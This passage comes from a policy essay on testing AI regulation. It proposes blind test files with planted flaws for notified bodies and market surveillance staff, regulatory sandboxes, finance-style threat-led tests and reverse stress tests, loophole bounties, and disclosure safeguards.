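A covert purchase is a good way to catch a provider that files one version and sells another. It does not measure how well reviewers detect hazards, because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a real product. Measuring that requires sending reviewers files with planted flaws. Article 14 does not list a power to submit false applications to notified bodies. The list is a minimum, so member states could add this power, but getting consent would be simpler. Notified bodies could agree to receive some disguised test files each year without knowing when. Similarly, when US federal agencies test employees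 for drugs, at least 3% of the samples they send to laboratories must be blind samples whose contents the agency already knows. Most of those are drug-free.

Most Annex III systems never go to a notified body, so the test also has to include market surveillance staff. A colleague could mix sealed files in with the documents these staff receive from real providers.

Researchers can start without new powers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A university could therefore build flawed systems in a laboratory and have volunteer assessors review them. The research agreement should let the university publish the detection rate whatever it is, because a certifier with a low rate will want to keep it private.

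Another option is a regulatory sandbox, in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before it goes on sale. The EU AI Act's *Chapter VI* requires every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2027, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the AI Office may set up another at EU level. Article 57 of the Act requires the provider and the authority to agree on a plan with safeguards, and identifying risks is one of the stated aims.

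Sandboxes are for providers and prospective providers, so an outside tester would need to partner with a company. The company could submit its real product and several deliberately flawed versions. The officials who approve the plan would know about the flaws, so other officials would have to do the review. The authority should also make sure that the company doesn't keep a sandbox report for any flawed version, because providers can use these reports as evidence of compliance.

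### Threat-led tests in finance

In 2018, the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated cyberattacks on financial firms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required these tests at firms that authorities select. Specialists first study which criminals or states might attack the firm and how. A red team then imitates those attacks on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while the firm's defenders do not know it is a test. Afterwards, both sides review the attacks together, and the firm writes a repair plan.

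The same organisation could work for an AI rule:

| | Tests under DORA | A possible version for an AI rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes the test | Large banks, payment firms, exchanges and insurers that authorities select | Notified bodies, certifiers and market surveillance authorities |
| How often | Normally every three years | Before a rule takes effect, then every year |
| Who knows | A small team inside the firm, the testers and the authority | One manager at each body, the builders and the panel |
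| Who sees the results | The firm, and the authority in summary | Each body sees its own results, and the public sees the overall rates |

A firm cannot pass or fail a TIBER-EU test, and nobody publishes the findings. This makes firms more willing to expose their weaknesses, but their customers learn nothing from the test. In a test of an AI rule, the public has a stronger claim to see at least the overall detection rate, because people who depend on a certificate did not choose the certifier.

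Each financial firm also runs and pays for its own test, which could tempt it to choose lenient testers. DORA limits this by letting the authority check the scope and by requiring the most important banks to use outside testers. For the same reason, a notified body should not choose the flaws planted to test it.

These tests find weaknesses in defences rather than in rules. A reverse stress test, another method from finance, is better suited to testing the rule itself. Banks usually run a stress test by assuming a bad event, such as a recession, and calculating their losses. In a reverse stress test, they start with a disastrous outcome and work out which events could cause it. For example, in 2026 the ECB asked 110 banks which geopolitical events could cut their core capital ratio by at least three percentage points.

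A legislator can do the same with a draft rule. Suppose a standard for emergency-call software required 95% overall accuracy. A product could pass while doing much worse for callers with strong accents. If they make one call in ten and the software gets 97% of the other calls right, it needs to get only 77% of theirs right to pass. If it gets all the other calls right, 50% is enough. In a region where they make only one call in 20, software that gets all the other calls right could get every one of theirs wrong and still pass. This calculation takes five minutes and nobody has to build anything, so it should come before the more expensive test with reviewers.

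### Attacking laws before they take effect

In *Hacking the Tax Code*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares tax loopholes to software vulnerabilities and tax lawyers to the hackers who exploit them. Software companies look for bugs before release, pay outsiders who report them afterwards, and fix them quickly, but legislators do little of this. For example, a tax law that the US Congress rushed through in 2017 contained an error that gave some bereaved military families surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress had not fixed it when Schneier wrote. Dark Reading's *Schneier on Hacking Society* describes his proposal that security experts help look for loopholes in legislation.

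AI could make such a search routine. Fratrič and colleagues think that, with enough computing power, governments or outside groups could publicly evaluate every new law for loopholes. In early 2025 their main obstacle was that language models were not good enough at turning legal text into formal rules. They sensibly leave the choice of amendment to people, since some loopholes do no harm. Schneier likewise argues in *Everything Is Hackable* (2023) that society has to judge whether a hack is a good idea before deciding to block it.

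Governments could also offer rewards for finding loopholes, as software companies do for bugs. A panel would pay the first person to report a workable loophole, with larger rewards for loopholes that could cause more harm. It would exclude anyone who had helped draft the rule, since a drafter could otherwise leave a loophole on purpose and tell a friend about it.

A reward may not attract the people who know the most. If a loophole saves a company the estimated €400,000 in compliance costs, a law firm with ten such clients could earn far more by selling them the loophole than from any plausible reward. Rewards would probably bring in students, academics and campaign groups. A duty to disclose may work better for professional advisers. Since 2004 Britain has required promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to report them to the tax authority, which received more than 2,000 reports in the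 first eight years and used them to change the law.

### Objections and safeguards

Publishing a loophole could teach companies to use it. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a bug before they publish the details, but changing a law takes longer. Even the fast-tracked amendments described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) took eight months from proposal to law. Testers could publish the detection rate at once, report the details privately to the Commission, and publish them once the loophole is fixed or after a fixed period, perhaps a year. Without a deadline, an authority may do nothing. GAO warned about forged radioactive material licences in 2007 and could still use them 15 years later.

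Keeping a loophole secret is also less useful now that AI can search for loopholes. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier writes that he is confident the big investment banks are already secretly using AI to search tax codes for them. He gives no evidence, but the banks have an obvious motive. If companies can find a loophole without help, hiding it mostly keeps the public from asking for a fix.

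A hazardous system built for a stress test could leak, but many rules can be tested with paperwork alone. If reviewers need a working model, the builders can plant a harmless stand-in, such as a model that reveals a made-up password instead of instructions for a weapon. They should keep it on isolated computers and delete it after the test. Leaked paperwork is also a risk, because real customers tried to buy from GAO's fake companies. An official who knows about the test should cancel any approval before it reaches a public database.

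Deception also takes up honest reviewers' time, and notified bodies may be scarce when the high-risk duties begin. The testers should pay the normal fee for each review and limit test files to a few per cent of a body's work, so that real applicants do not wait much longer. The deception is milder if reviewers consent in advance. Airport security staff, for example, know that some of the weapons on their X-ray screens are fake images, and the machine reveals each one after they respond. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and the testers should not name individuals or publish a ranking based on a handful of files, because even with 30 submissions, a reviewer who scores 60% may be as good as one who scores 75%.

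Finally, a rule that gains a clause after every round will become long, and long rules are expensive to follow and have more gaps between their parts. *Can we rely on law* describes an alternative that combines detailed rules for common situations with broad principles for unusual ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans agents without a peaceful justification "whatever their origin or method of production", so nobody can avoid the ban by inventing a new way to make them. The AI Act could similarly cover any arrangement that relies on an AI system's output, however many people or programs handle that output before the decision.

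Officials can stretch broad wording, so the controls should include harmless systems that an overzealous official might try to ban. Testers should also test the rule with individual clauses deleted. If reviewers catch just as many fresh hazards without a clause, and the clause has no other purpose, legislators can remove it.
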